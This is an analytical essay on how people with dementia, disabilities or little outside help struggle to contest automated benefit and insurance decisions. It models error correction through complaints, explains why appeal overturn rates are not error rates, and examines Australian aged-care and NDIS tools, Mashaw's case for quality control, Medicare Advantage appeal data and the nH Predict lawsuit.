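# Contesting AI decisions when the people affected cannot easily object

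## How automated decisions are corrected and who struggles to object

Public agencies and companies use software to make decisions about individuals, or to prepare decisions that an official then signs. The software may rank loan applications or calculate how much help at home a disabled person gets. Some of it learns patterns from past cases (machine learning), and much of it applies fixed rules or a statistical formula. All of it produces some wrong results. Many of the safeguards rely on complaint-driven correction, which means nobody looks for an error until someone objects. The person affected therefore has to check the decision, and that person may have an intellectual disability, dementia or a severe mental illness, be a child, be in crisis, or be unable to read the language of the decision letter.

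In an ordinary case, an 84-year-old woman with early dementia has help at home several days a week. An assessor visits and asks how she manages. She says she washes and cooks for herself, which was true two years ago. The assessor enters her answers, and software turns them into a funding level lower than her old one. A letter arrives with the new level and a deadline for objecting.

The woman is invented, but Australia has run its home care in much the same way since November 2025. Assessors enter what they learn about an older person into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which uses a "rules-based algorithm" to sort people into funding levels, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system*. An assessor who thinks the level is wrong cannot change it. Liao reported in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early official guidance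 had promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before launch. Formally, officials called assessment delegates set the funding level, but they must follow the method in the rules, according to staff emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026).

### The steps of an objection

To get the decision corrected, the woman has to receive the notice, understand it, suspect an error, find the right route, gather evidence, meet the deadline, argue her case and make sure the agency carries out the result.

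To receive notice of a decision, a person needs a stable address and someone who opens the post and can tell the notice from a circular. It also helps to know that software played a part. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) presents recommendations from a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers. It calls notice an essential prerequisite for contesting a decision and warns that the person affected often cannot see the software at work.

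Understanding the notice is harder. Landau and colleagues want it to contain enough detail for the person, or whoever helps her, to see how the decision was made and what she must present to contest it. Australian practice does not yet meet this standard. The department's *New framework planning* (2026) records that people consulted about a coming overhaul of disability funding did not understand how rules would set their budgets or how their assessment scores would affect the calculation. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found that public information about the aged-care tool did not adequately explain how answers turn into results, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

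Then she has to suspect that something is wrong. The burden of detecting the error falls on her, as the philosophers Huang and Grote (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*. Landau and colleagues list the sources of error: poor training data, rules that misstate the law, false or incomplete facts about the individual, an official who misreads the output, and the limits of a probabilistic tool, which is wrong some of the time even when everyone uses it properly. Of these, she can realistically check just the facts about herself, and only if she sees the recorded answers as well as the funding level. Even that check may fail in her case, because she would be relying on the same memory that supplied the answers.

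It is often hard to find out how to contest a decision. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) cites a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a platform's moderation decision. Users often had no instructions on how to start. Some decisions cannot be contested at all. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which funds support for disabled people, began reducing budgets for two kinds of support in October 2026. In *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026), officials told participants that the change "isn't a reviewable decision". The cut came from new legislation, and officials do not attribute it to software, but ruling out a review blocks objections whether or not software made the decision.

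How much evidence does she need? Huang and Grote separate two standards. Under the first, she has to show a serious possibility of error, enough to trigger a review. Under the second, she has to show enough for the reviewer to overturn the decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, identify three kinds of evidence that justify a reversal by the decision-maker's own standards:

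- several models with equally good support disagree about this person;
- the software worked from wrong information about her;
- a fact that the software never considered settles the matter the other way.

Disagreement between models does not arise when a decision follows a single set of fixed rules. Where it does arise, a layperson could hardly demonstrate it, because she would need rival models. She can hope to show that information was wrong or a fact was missing, for example with a therapist's report or a record of falls kept by her daughter. Somebody has to ask for the report and perhaps pay for it.

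If she needed three weeks to find someone to go through the letter with her, she has three fewer weeks to gather evidence before the deadline.

The rules of a review determine what a person may argue. Under the coming NDIS system, officials will use a fixed method to derive a budget from a needs assessment. *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026), a fact sheet from the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, describes how people will challenge those budgets, though the system's start has since been delayed to April 2027. When someone disputes the amount, reviewers will ask whether the assessment captured the person's needs accurately and whether the official applied the method correctly. A complaint that the method itself gives too little to people with a particular combination of disabilities doesn't fit either question well. The person can ask for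 a replacement assessment, but it may come out lower than the first, and someone who already struggles to get by could sensibly decide not to take that risk.

Winning an appeal may not settle the matter either. The department says the external tribunal will have the same powers as the original official. But disability organisations argued in People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’* that, under the changes, the tribunal could no longer vary a plan and could only send it back to the original decision-maker for reassessment.

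Because the steps come in sequence, modest differences at each one compound. Someone with a 90 percent chance of clearing each step she reaches completes all eight about 43 percent of the time, while someone with a 70 percent chance does so about 6 percent of the time. These chances are made up, and real steps are not independent, but the multiplication explains how a process can look passable at every stage and still let hardly anyone through.

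Some Australian figures show that objections can end without a ruling even after people have found out how to make them. Liao counted 989 requests for review of the tool's decisions, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had closed 606 of them. It changed 132 decisions and upheld 92. Applicants withdrew 215 requests, and the department found that another 102 had no legal standing. So more than half of the closed requests ended without a ruling on whether the funding level was right. Some people who withdrew may have got what they wanted informally and others may have given up, but the figures don't separate the two groups.

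### Contestability, explanation and recourse

Contestability means that people can, in practice, challenge a decision and have it changed if it is wrong. A right of appeal that nobody can use does not provide contestability. Some writers use the term more narrowly. Huang and Grote, for instance, use it to mean giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that someone revoke the decision.

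A person usually needs an explanation of an automated decision in order to object to it, but she can have a clear explanation and nowhere to take her objection. The explanation can also be weak evidence of an error. Freiesleben and colleagues examined common techniques for explaining machine-learning models, including counterfactual explanations ("with a higher income you would have got the loan"). They argue that, even combined with sound human intuitions, such explanations reveal only that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to the person's, not that it erred in hers.

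Recourse means changing one's own situation to get a better result next time, for example by paying off a debt before applying for a loan again. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a person seeking recourse accepts the decision as valid, while a person contesting it presumes that it may be wrong. Huang and Grote add that recourse concerns a future decision and contestability a past one. Advice on recourse has to concern things a person can change, whereas the best grounds for a challenge often concern things she cannot, such as race or age.

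Recourse is close to absurd for care budgets, because a person would have to become more disabled to get a larger one. Yet something like it can be the only option left. NDIS participants who cannot seek review of the October reductions may still request a change of plan if there has been a significant and ongoing change in their abilities or circumstances. This helps people whose condition has worsened, but not those whose budget was too low from the start.

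### Where an objection can go

In an internal review, the body that made the decision looks at it again. This is usually the cheapest route and the least independent. In an external appeal, a separate body, often a tribunal, reconsiders the case and may be able to replace the decision. For example, Australians unhappy with the internal review of a National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) decision can go to the Administrative Review Tribunal.

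An ombudsman is a public official who investigates poor administration and recommends remedies, but usually cannot impose them. In an October 2026 report, the Australian Ombudsman found that the department had administered the aged-care assessment system unreasonably, and recommended that parliament let delegates substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate. EconoTimes reported that the department only "noted" the recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases.

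When someone challenges a decision in court, the judge typically rules on whether it was lawful and leaves its merits to the agency. Courts can compel an agency to act, but organisations and individuals whose views Lyons and colleagues analysed complained that court action is expensive and depends on underfunded and overworked legal aid.

### Capacity to contest

Capacity to contest is a person's ability, with the help actually available, to notice an error, object and see the objection through. It is distinct from two older terms, legal capacity and mental capacity. Legal capacity is the law's recognition that a person holds rights and can exercise them. The UN disability convention extends this recognition to disabled people on an equal basis with others. Mental capacity, as doctors and courts use the term, is a person's ability to understand the information relevant to a particular decision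 at a particular time, retain it, weigh it and communicate a choice.

A person can have one of these capacities and lack another. The woman of 84 may have full legal capacity, and enough mental capacity to decide who comes into her house and when, but no prospect of assembling a case in time. Another woman with far more advanced dementia may have a son who reads every letter and readily challenges the agency. She lacks mental capacity for the matter but has a good capacity to contest, which she would lose if her son moved abroad.

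Capacity to contest depends on the process and the available help as well as on the person, so officials can raise or lower it without anyone's health changing. A phone call after the letter or a deadline that pauses while someone looks for help would raise it. The US Supreme Court took a similar view in a 1970 welfare case, cited by Landau and colleagues, when it required a hearing "tailored to the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Officials can also restrict who may help. Since August 2026, only NDIS participants, their plan nominees or child representatives have been able to request an early plan reassessment (NDIS, 2026). A neighbour or support worker who spots a problem now has to get one of them to make the request.

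Different groups are likely to stop at different points in the process, given what each step demands. For people with intellectual disabilities, the first serious obstacle is understanding a dense letter, and another is writing an argument. Respondents to the department's *NDIS Rules public consultation on new framework planning* asked for more accessible formats, but these help with only part of the problem. The NDIS published an Easy Read explanation of its October reductions, but even participants who fully understood it had no review they could request.

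Dementia most affects a person's ability to suspect an error and keep track of a deadline. It may also make errors more likely. Some of the complaints that advocates described to HelloCare (2026) involved priority ratings that did not reflect a person's dementia. Severe mental illness often fluctuates, so someone who could manage every step in a good month may get the letter in a bad one, or may start an objection and be unable to keep it going through a review, which for aged care can take up to 90 days.

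Children mostly depend on an adult to find and use the objection process, and have little chance if that adult is absent or has opposing interests. A person in crisis, such as someone newly homeless or in hospital, may never see the notice or may see it only after the deadline. People who don't know the language a decision is written in tend to get no further than trying to understand it, and a translated letter does not help them much if the hearing has no interpreter. Poverty makes all of these problems worse. Landau and colleagues note that many people cannot pay a lawyer, that free legal services have little capacity, and that appeals take time away from work or caring.

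### A claim to test, and evidence from human decisions

The central claim is that where correction depends on complaints, wrong decisions about people who struggle to object stay uncorrected more often than equally wrong decisions about other people. Researchers could test this by sampling decisions at random, having independent reviewers identify the wrong ones, and comparing the share of those that complaints had corrected in each group. Equal shares would count against the claim. If the claim is true, effective help with objecting, or checks that need no objection, should narrow the gap.

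Complaint numbers alone cannot show whether automated decisions are good. Few complaints from people with dementia could mean that decisions about them are good, or that they do not report bad ones. The Ombudsman's investigation did not establish how often the Australian tool gave a wrong result, so the 989 requests cannot be compared with the number of errors. The UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* argues that automated budgets will most often misjudge people with complex disabilities, though it does not measure this. If it is right, errors will be most common among some of the people least able to report them.

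Much of the evidence on who objects, and what helps them, comes from decisions made by human officials. It is relevant because automated decisions usually go through the same process of letters, deadlines and tribunals. Lyons and colleagues studied 65 submissions on Australia's proposed AI ethics principles and found that most envisaged the same review processes for algorithmic decisions as for human ones. This shows which processes institutions expect to use, but not that those processes work. Most submissions came from academia and the private sector, and the researchers noted that many voices were missing, particularly those of vulnerable communities.

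Findings about unopened post, missed deadlines and the cost of a lawyer should therefore apply fairly well to automated decisions. Findings about whether people suspect an error are less safe to apply, since people may trust a computed result more or less than an official's judgment. Evidence and argument also work differently when a decision is automated. A claimant can ask a human assessor for reasons and perhaps change the assessor's mind, but an Australian assessor may agree that a computed funding level is wrong and still be unable to change it.

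A faulty rule affects everyone with a disease, whereas an assessor who underestimates the disease affects only the people she assesses, and a colleague may judge the next case better. In June 2026 the Australian government announced a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly missed the urgency of rapidly deteriorating cases. One persistent objector can expose such an error, and people who never complained will benefit if the agency corrects the rule as well as the objector's file.

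## The theory of error correction by complaint

Someone who keeps objecting may get a faulty rule changed for everyone, but most successful objections correct only one file. Simple arithmetic shows how many errors this leaves uncorrected and how little an agency can learn about them from complaints.

### A model with two groups

Suppose an agency gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. A person who receives a wrong decision objects with probability *a*, and that objection succeeds with probability *s*. Complaints then correct a share *a·s* of the errors, and the share of all decisions that stay wrong is *e*(1 − *a·s*).

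Suppose two groups of 10,000 people are waiting for a decision about care at home. Everyone in the first group has a relative who reads the letters and makes the phone calls, and nobody in the second has such help. The software has an error rate of 10 percent for both groups, so each starts with 1,000 wrong decisions. In the first group, half of the wronged people object and 80 percent of those win, which corrects 400 errors and leaves 600. In the second, 5 percent object and half of those win, which corrects 25 errors and leaves 975. The figures are invented, but they show that one group can be left with many more errors than another even when the software treats them identically.

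The agency sees 425 successful challenges, and 94 percent of them come from people with help. If it studies those cases for errors, it will mostly find the ones that affect people with relatives to help them. It will hardly ever see the errors typical in decisions about people who live alone, such as those based on an inflated account of what someone can manage, which nobody else was present to correct.

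A better tribunal would do little to change this. Even if every wronged person who objected without help won, complaints would correct only 50 of the 1,000 errors. If half of the wronged people objected without help, and their odds of winning stayed the same, complaints would correct 250. Halving the error rate would prevent 500 errors without anyone having to object.

The agency also cannot infer the number of errors from the number of complaints. It receives 50 objections from wronged people without help, of which 25 succeed. It would receive the same number, with the same success rate, if only 1 percent of decisions were wrong and half of the 100 people affected objected. That would leave 75 errors uncorrected instead of 975, but the appeal files would look the same. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor the volume of challenges, since a high rate may suggest flaws in the system.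 This is sensible, but a low rate does not show that errors are rare.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

Some people also appeal decisions that are correct. If 2 percent of the 9,000 people with help whose decisions were correct appeal and lose, they add 180 appeals to the 500 from people who were wronged. Of the 680 appeals, 400 succeed, which is an overturn rate of 59 percent. A newspaper could report that most of the agency's decisions are wrong when challenged, and readers would probably conclude that most of its decisions are wrong. A minister could answer that appeals overturn only 4 percent of all decisions. Both figures would be accurate, but neither is the error rate, which is 10 percent.

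The gap arises because, in this example, a person with a wrong decision is 25 times as likely to object as a person with a correct one, so errors are far more common among appeals than among all decisions. Suppose people without help are also a tenth as likely to object to a correct decision.

| | People with help | People without help |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
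| Objections to wrong decisions | 500 | 50 |
| Objections to correct decisions | 180 | 18 |
| Successful objections | 400 | 25 |
| Overturn rate | 59% | 37% |
| Errors that remain | 600 | 975 |

The agency makes just as many mistakes about people without help as about people with it, and leaves far more of those mistakes uncorrected. People without help have a lower overturn rate because they argue their cases less well. An official who compared the overturn rates would wrongly conclude that the agency serves them better.

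Trends in the overturn rate are just as hard to interpret. If the error rate for people with help doubled to 20 percent, their overturn rate would rise from 59 to 69 percent. If the error rate stayed the same but half of the hopeless appeals disappeared, perhaps because a charity began advising people which cases to drop, the overturn rate would rise to 68 percent.

The US Supreme Court faced this problem in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits without a hearing, and groups supporting him pointed to the high share of appeals that succeeded. According to the opinion, published by FindLaw, the two sides gave reversal rates ranging from 58.6 percent of appealed reconsideration decisions to 3.3 percent overall. These are close to the 59 and 4 percent in the model, but that doesn't mean 10 percent of the real decisions were wrong. The Court observed that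 "bare statistics" rarely measure the fairness of a process well, and treated the rates as relevant but not controlling. It ruled that the government could stop disability benefits without first holding an evidentiary hearing.

The Court also had a reason specific to the programme, which let claimants submit new evidence at any stage. New medical examinations took place in roughly 30 to 40 percent of appealed cases. A reversal might therefore mean that the file had improved, not that the first official had misread it. Whether the original decision counts as an error depends on what one wants to measure. An official can read an incomplete file correctly and still end benefits for someone who was disabled all along. This may be the most common kind of mistake for people who struggle to assemble evidence.

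The same caution applies to success rates in litigation over software. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions, of which 120 had ended. The challengers succeeded in 102 of those (85 percent). Stewart warns of substantial selection effects, and the method of collection adds to them, because the search for regulators' actions included consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000, and the study counts formal findings and settlements of that size as successes.

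Debt cases in American courts show that the lack of an objection is poor evidence that a decision was right. A court can give judgment by default when the person sued does not respond, and *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites studies in which about nine in ten debt defendants never answered the claim. In Los Angeles, staff lawyers check proposed default judgments in some categories of debt case. Even after that check, a case-by-case review found that more than 10 percent of the judgments had legal defects that should have blocked them or materially reduced the sum. Another 30 percent had flaws serious enough to require refiling or amendment. These were creditors' claims that a court had approved, so the percentages do not measure the error rate of any benefits software.

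### What a random sample adds

An agency can estimate its error rate by having an independent reviewer check a random sample of its decisions. If the true rate is 10 percent, a sample of 500 should contain about 50 errors. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points, so about 95 percent of such samples would put the rate between 7.4 and 12.6 percent. Complaints cannot provide this estimate, however many there are, because the people who complain select themselves rather than being chosen at random.

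Comparing groups requires more checks. If the agency splits its 500 checks evenly between people with and without help, the margin for each group widens to about 3.7 points, and the agency could easily miss a modest difference between them.

A sample estimates the error rate but doesn't identify everyone who was wronged. If the agency checked 500 decisions about people without help, it would find about 50 errors, twice as many as complaints corrected, and could correct them. The other 950 wronged people would be no better off unless the agency used what it had learned to search for similar cases or fix the rule.

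Whether a review finds errors also depends on what the reviewers look at. The woman with early dementia, for example, told her assessor that she still cooks for herself. A reviewer who only rereads her file will pass it as correct, because the recorded answers lead to the recorded funding level. Finding the error would take a visit or a call to her daughter, which costs more. The sample must also be random in practice. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (1989), a report by the US government's audit office, found that one quality-control scheme was unreliable partly because regional offices did not select cases randomly and let staff review claims they had decided themselves.

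Rare faults are a weak spot. Suppose a rule mishandles one uncommon disease and affects ten people in 10,000. A random sample of 500 will miss all ten about 60 percent of the time. If the ten have help, the chance that at least one of them objects and wins is above 99 percent. If they do not, it is 22 percent. So complaints are much the better detector of rare faults among people who can readily object, while the sample does better among people who can't. (This treats each person's chances as independent. An unreadable letter sent to all ten would make complaints less reliable.)

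### Mashaw's argument for quality control

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before officials could end someone's welfare payments. According to *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, the premise was that agencies would decide more accurately if individuals had procedural rights like those they have in court.

Jerry Mashaw, a legal scholar who studied benefit agencies, thought this was not enough. In a 1973 report and a 1974 article, "The Management Side of Due Process", he argued that accuracy in welfare needed quality control as well as hearings. Marcus and colleagues quote his objection that hearings and appeals suit only people who are "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program" and good at putting a case together, or who can get help from someone like that. Most welfare claimants did not fit that description. Edward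 Sparer had written in 1965 that of several hundred people refused aid in one study, only two knew enough about the hearing process to use it, so *a* in the model could hardly have been above 1 percent.

Mashaw wanted agencies to set concrete standards for accuracy, timeliness and fairness, continually audit their decisions against those standards, and respond to recurring errors, for example with training or extra staff. Agencies, rather than claimants, would then be responsible for finding errors.

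He had written the 1973 report for the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. That June, the conference adopted much of the idea in *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits*. It noted that claimants often lacked the resources to prepare a claim adequately or to appeal, and it urged agencies to start building statistical systems to measure accuracy. It also made two recommendations that are still useful. The first was to evaluate how well officials had developed the evidence separately from whether they had decided correctly on it, a distinction that matters when a file is consistent but false. The second was to find out how far claimants' personal resources, social status and access to help affected the results, which would mean comparing groups much like the two in the model.

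Other critics wanted to change how hearings work. Jacobus tenBroek, a law professor and disability rights advocate, argued in 1956 that hearing officers should help claimants identify the issue and sort their evidence. Without such help, he wrote, fair hearings would be "a sham and a farce". Judge Henry Friendly proposed in 1975 that in areas of mass decision-making a neutral official, rather than the parties, should be mainly responsible for gathering the facts. Both proposals would raise *s*, the chance of winning for those who object, but people who never ask for a hearing would gain little. Mashaw's proposal would lower *e*, which helps people whether or not they object.

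Quality control can fail as well. Ames and colleagues tested a programme at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals in which expert lawyers reviewed randomly selected draft decisions, and the selected cases fared no better than the rest. This does not refute Mashaw, who wanted agencies to act on recurring errors as well as inspect files, but it means that an agency can have a quality programme without making its decisions more accurate.

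### From individual hearings to whole systems

Software strengthens the case for looking at systems, because one mistake in the code repeats across many cases, and errors that look separate may all come from it. *The Automated Administrative State*, an article on American agencies' use of automation, describes how programmers built wrong rules into public-benefits systems, more often through inattention than malice.

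Legal tests designed for individual disputes are poorly suited to errors that a computer system repeats across many people. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a court deciding whether someone is owed an extra safeguard weighs the person's interest, the reliability of the existing procedure and the likely value of the safeguard, and the cost to the public. *Technological Due Process* (Citron 2008) points out that deciphering a system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit accumulates across all the inaccurate decisions based on that logic. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to examine the code, and the fault costs each person $3,000. For a single claim, the examination costs 20 times the loss. It pays for itself once 20 people share the fault. With 500 people, it could prevent $1.5 million in losses, but a court that hears one claim at a time may never add those losses up.

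Citron also argues that automation devalues hearings, because people get no meaningful notice and hearing officers tend to assume the computer is infallible. If she is right, automation lowers both *a* and *s*, and complaints correct fewer errors than they did when officials made the same decisions by hand.

Later writers have mostly wanted to combine the two routes. *The Scored Society* (Citron and Pasquale, 2014) calls for regulators to test automated scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and for individuals to have meaningful opportunities to challenge scores that miscategorise them. Marcus and colleagues want the constitutional doctrine to change. They argue that the problem in American civil courts is "litigant incapacity", not a shortage of formal rights, because people already have procedures they cannot use. They therefore want judges to draw out the relevant facts and courts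 to monitor their own systems for error.

Their best legal support is *Turner v. Rogers* (2011), about a father facing jail over unpaid child support. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to an appointed lawyer, but that the proceedings could still be unfair without substitute safeguards, such as a judge who asks whether the parent is able to pay. This support is narrow because the case concerned a person's liberty and a single question of fact, and the judge's question helps only if the person is in court. Extending the ruling to audits of benefits software would take several steps that the Court has not taken.

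### The case for individual appeals

The economic argument for appeals, made by Shavell (1995) in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, is that they use the losing parties' own information about mistakes. This reduces errors at low cost because the appeal body hears only some of the cases. The model's results support this argument. Among people with help, 680 reviews correct 400 errors, or 1.7 reviews per correction. Checking all 10,000 decisions and correcting the same 80 percent of the errors examined would take 12.5 reviews per correction.

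Appeals from people without help still take only 2.7 reviews per correction (68 reviews for 25 corrections), but they correct very few of the errors, because hardly any reach a reviewer. The argument is sound where most people with a wrong decision can tell that it is wrong and act on it. It also assumes that the alternative is to check everything, but a random sample of 500 takes fewer reviews than those 680 appeals, although a review that includes a home visit may cost more than an appeal on the papers. The agency's accounts also leave out the claimant's time, travel and lost wages.

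Appeals may also improve decisions that nobody appeals. In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that the threat of appeal leads decision-makers to decide better, and that it uses no resources if they can anticipate when an appeal would come. But decision-makers who can anticipate appeals have less reason to be careful with people who rarely object. In the model, a wrong decision has a 40 percent chance of being reversed if the person affected has help, and a 2.5 percent chance if they don't. An official who can tell the two groups apart therefore has 16 times as much reason to be careful with people who have help. Software applies the same rules to everybody and cannot single people out in this way unless its designers let it, so automation may spread the benefit of the threat more evenly. But the threat then has to reach whoever designs and maintains the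 rules, and that person may never hear that a decision was reversed on appeal.

Another reason for keeping appeals has nothing to do with efficiency. An auditor checks a decision against the agency's standard, but the person affected knows what it does to her life, and may care more about keeping the same carer than about an extra hour of care a week. An audit might even reduce her funding, if the reviewer decides that the mistake was in her favour. Despite his interest in management, Mashaw criticised the Supreme Court in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for dwelling on questions of technique at the expense of value.

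This seems right as a reason never to replace appeals with audits. The argument applies when the person, or someone who knows her wishes, can explain her view and the reviewer may consider it. A reviewer who may only check whether an official applied a formula correctly cannot use her account of what the loss means to her. If she cannot object at all, no reviewer hears her view, and sending an auditor to visit her and ask for it would show her more respect than giving her a right to appeal that she cannot use.

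The strongest argument is that one ruling can benefit everyone. If a faulty rule affects 100 people who have no help, and each has only a 2.5 percent chance of objecting and winning, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92 percent. So when an error affects many people, it might hardly matter that most of them cannot object, provided the agency changes the rule after the first success and reviews the closed files.

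The 92 percent figure depends heavily on the proviso. If only one success in ten leads the agency to change the rule, the figure falls to 22 percent. An agency may prefer to pay the objector and keep the rule, and the objector will often be content with that. Shavell (2010) notes that an appellant may not benefit from a reversal as society would, for instance when the reversal makes new law that doesn't matter to the appellant. Someone who has her care hours back has little reason to spend another year fighting for a precedent. Even a clear ruling may affect only one case. Australian officials, for example, did not apply tribunal rulings against Robodebt, an automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, to other people's debts. And if the error lies in the facts about one person, such as a misheard answer, there is no general rule to correct.

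Class actions decide many people's claims in one case, which makes it easier for a ruling to spread. The US veterans court recognised in August 2018 that it could hear class actions over system-wide problems, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Someone still has to notice that the problem is system-wide, which is hard to do from a single letter. Stewart argues that algorithms make this easier in one respect, because they treat thousands of cases identically, which leaves patterns that anyone with access to the results can test. In a case settled in 2023 for $365,000, the US employment regulator showed that iTutorGroup's hiring software had filtered out applicants over 55. The evidence came from comparing results across applicants, whereas a rejected applicant would have had only her own result.

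## What appeal statistics show

Few agencies release results that outsiders could compare as the regulator did with iTutorGroup's, but some publish how many people appealed and how many succeeded. Four programmes publish enough to follow decisions from the initial refusal through to appeal: two kinds of American health insurance, Britain's main disability benefit, and Australia's NDIS. The role of software differs among them, and none publishes separate figures for appeals against automated decisions.

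### American health insurance

Medicare Advantage plans are taxpayer-funded health plans that private insurers run, mainly for older people. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before they can have certain expensive care, such as chemotherapy or a stay in a skilled nursing facility. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of federal data by the health policy organisation KFF, reports that insurers refused 4.1 million of 52.8 million requests (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients, or people acting for them, appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 percent of the refusals that were appealed.

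Of the 4.1 million refusals, roughly 470,000 went to appeal and insurers reversed 380,000 of them. The other 3.6 million went unchallenged. Even on the generous assumption that an appeal always reaches the right answer, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9 to 98 percent, because insurers reversed 9 percent of all refusals on appeal and upheld only 2 percent.

Even the 9 percent may overstate how often insurers misjudged a request. As with the reversals in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, an appeal may have succeeded because the file was more complete by then. KFF notes that the first request could have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. The patient still had to wait for care that the insurer eventually agreed to cover.

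Differences between insurers are no easier to interpret. Members of Kaiser plans appealed 1.6 percent of refusals and won 51 percent of those appeals, while CVS members appealed 19.9 percent of refusals. Centene refused 12.3 percent of requests, well above the average, and reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals that members appealed. It may refuse requests too readily, or it may be quick to reverse a refusal when a member appeals.

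The government's traditional Medicare programme requires prior approval for far fewer services. In 2022 its patients and suppliers appealed 1.5 percent of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9 percent of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6 percent of refusals and won 26.3 percent of the appeals. Equipment suppliers may appeal only their strongest cases while ambulance companies also appeal weaker ones, so the higher success rate for equipment does not necessarily mean that officials judge those requests worse.

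These figures do not show how much software contributed to the decisions. KFF mentions that insurers use artificial intelligence to review requests, but the totals insurers report to the government cover approvals, refusals and appeals regardless of whether a person or software made the decision. Traditional Medicare began testing such tools in January 2026, for selected services in six states.

Americans who buy their own insurance through HealthCare.gov, the Affordable Care Act marketplace, appeal far less. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) counts 451 million claims for treatment by doctors and hospitals in the insurers' networks. Insurers denied about 85 million (19 percent). Members appealed at least 262,982 of those denials (0.3 percent), and insurers upheld 66 percent of the denials they reconsidered. At least 5,881 disputes went on to an independent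 reviewer, roughly one for every 14,000 denied claims.

These denials come after treatment, so the dispute is about who pays. Administrative problems account for 25 percent of the reasons insurers recorded, and a lack of medical necessity for only 5 percent. A claim still counts as denied if the hospital files a new one and gets paid. Some of the 85 million denials therefore left the patient nothing to appeal, and the 0.3 percent appeal rate is not comparable with the 11.5 percent for Medicare Advantage.

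### The "90% error rate" of nH Predict

A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, one of the two largest Medicare Advantage insurers, has made a reversal rate widely known as an error rate. The case concerns nH Predict, a program developed by naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020. According to the patients' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), the program predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, whatever the patient's doctors advised. UnitedHealth denies this, and told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict for coverage decisions. The two sides therefore disagree about how far the decisions were automated.

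The plaintiffs open their complaint by claiming that UnitedHealth knows the model "has a 90% error rate". They later explain that over 90 percent of denials are reversed, either in an internal appeal or by an administrative law judge. They allege this "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have not yet proved it. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, points out that the figure is a share of the denials that people challenged. The plaintiffs also say that roughly 0.2 percent of people appeal their denials.

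At those rates, people appeal 200 of every 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals. Nobody has examined the other 99,800 denials. If a tenth of them were wrong, the error rate across all 100,000 would be about 10 percent. It would reach 90 percent only if the unappealed denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, and the complaint contains no evidence for that.

The two figures also can't be combined, because the 0.2 percent comes from an earlier KFF analysis of marketplace claims, and the Medicare Advantage appeal rate is more than 50 times as high. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies the 90 percent figure and says it appears to relate to the whole market rather than its own plans. Federal data cannot resolve the dispute because they don't break appeals down by type of care.

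Another of the plaintiffs' allegations weakens their own statistic. They say UnitedHealth usually defaults or pays rather than contest appeals that reach a judge, so that no case gets far enough for a court to review the whole practice. UnitedHealth denies this too. If this is true, a reversal at that stage is poor evidence that the original denial was wrong. It would also mean the company had found a cheap way to stop successful appeals from helping anyone else.

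According to the complaint, the patients fared much worse than a 90 percent success rate would suggest. Gene Lokken, who was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle, lost his appeals, and his family paid at least $12,000 a month for his care until he died. Frank Perry lost four appeals, though his wife, a physician, once got a refusal changed by phoning the company. A hospital case worker appealed for Darlene Buckner after her heart surgery and won the next day. Glennette Kell won her first appeal, but by then a second denial letter had arrived. People who sue are not a typical sample, since those who won and got their care had less reason to go to court. Still, in two of these cases a professional got the decision changed for a seriously ill patient.

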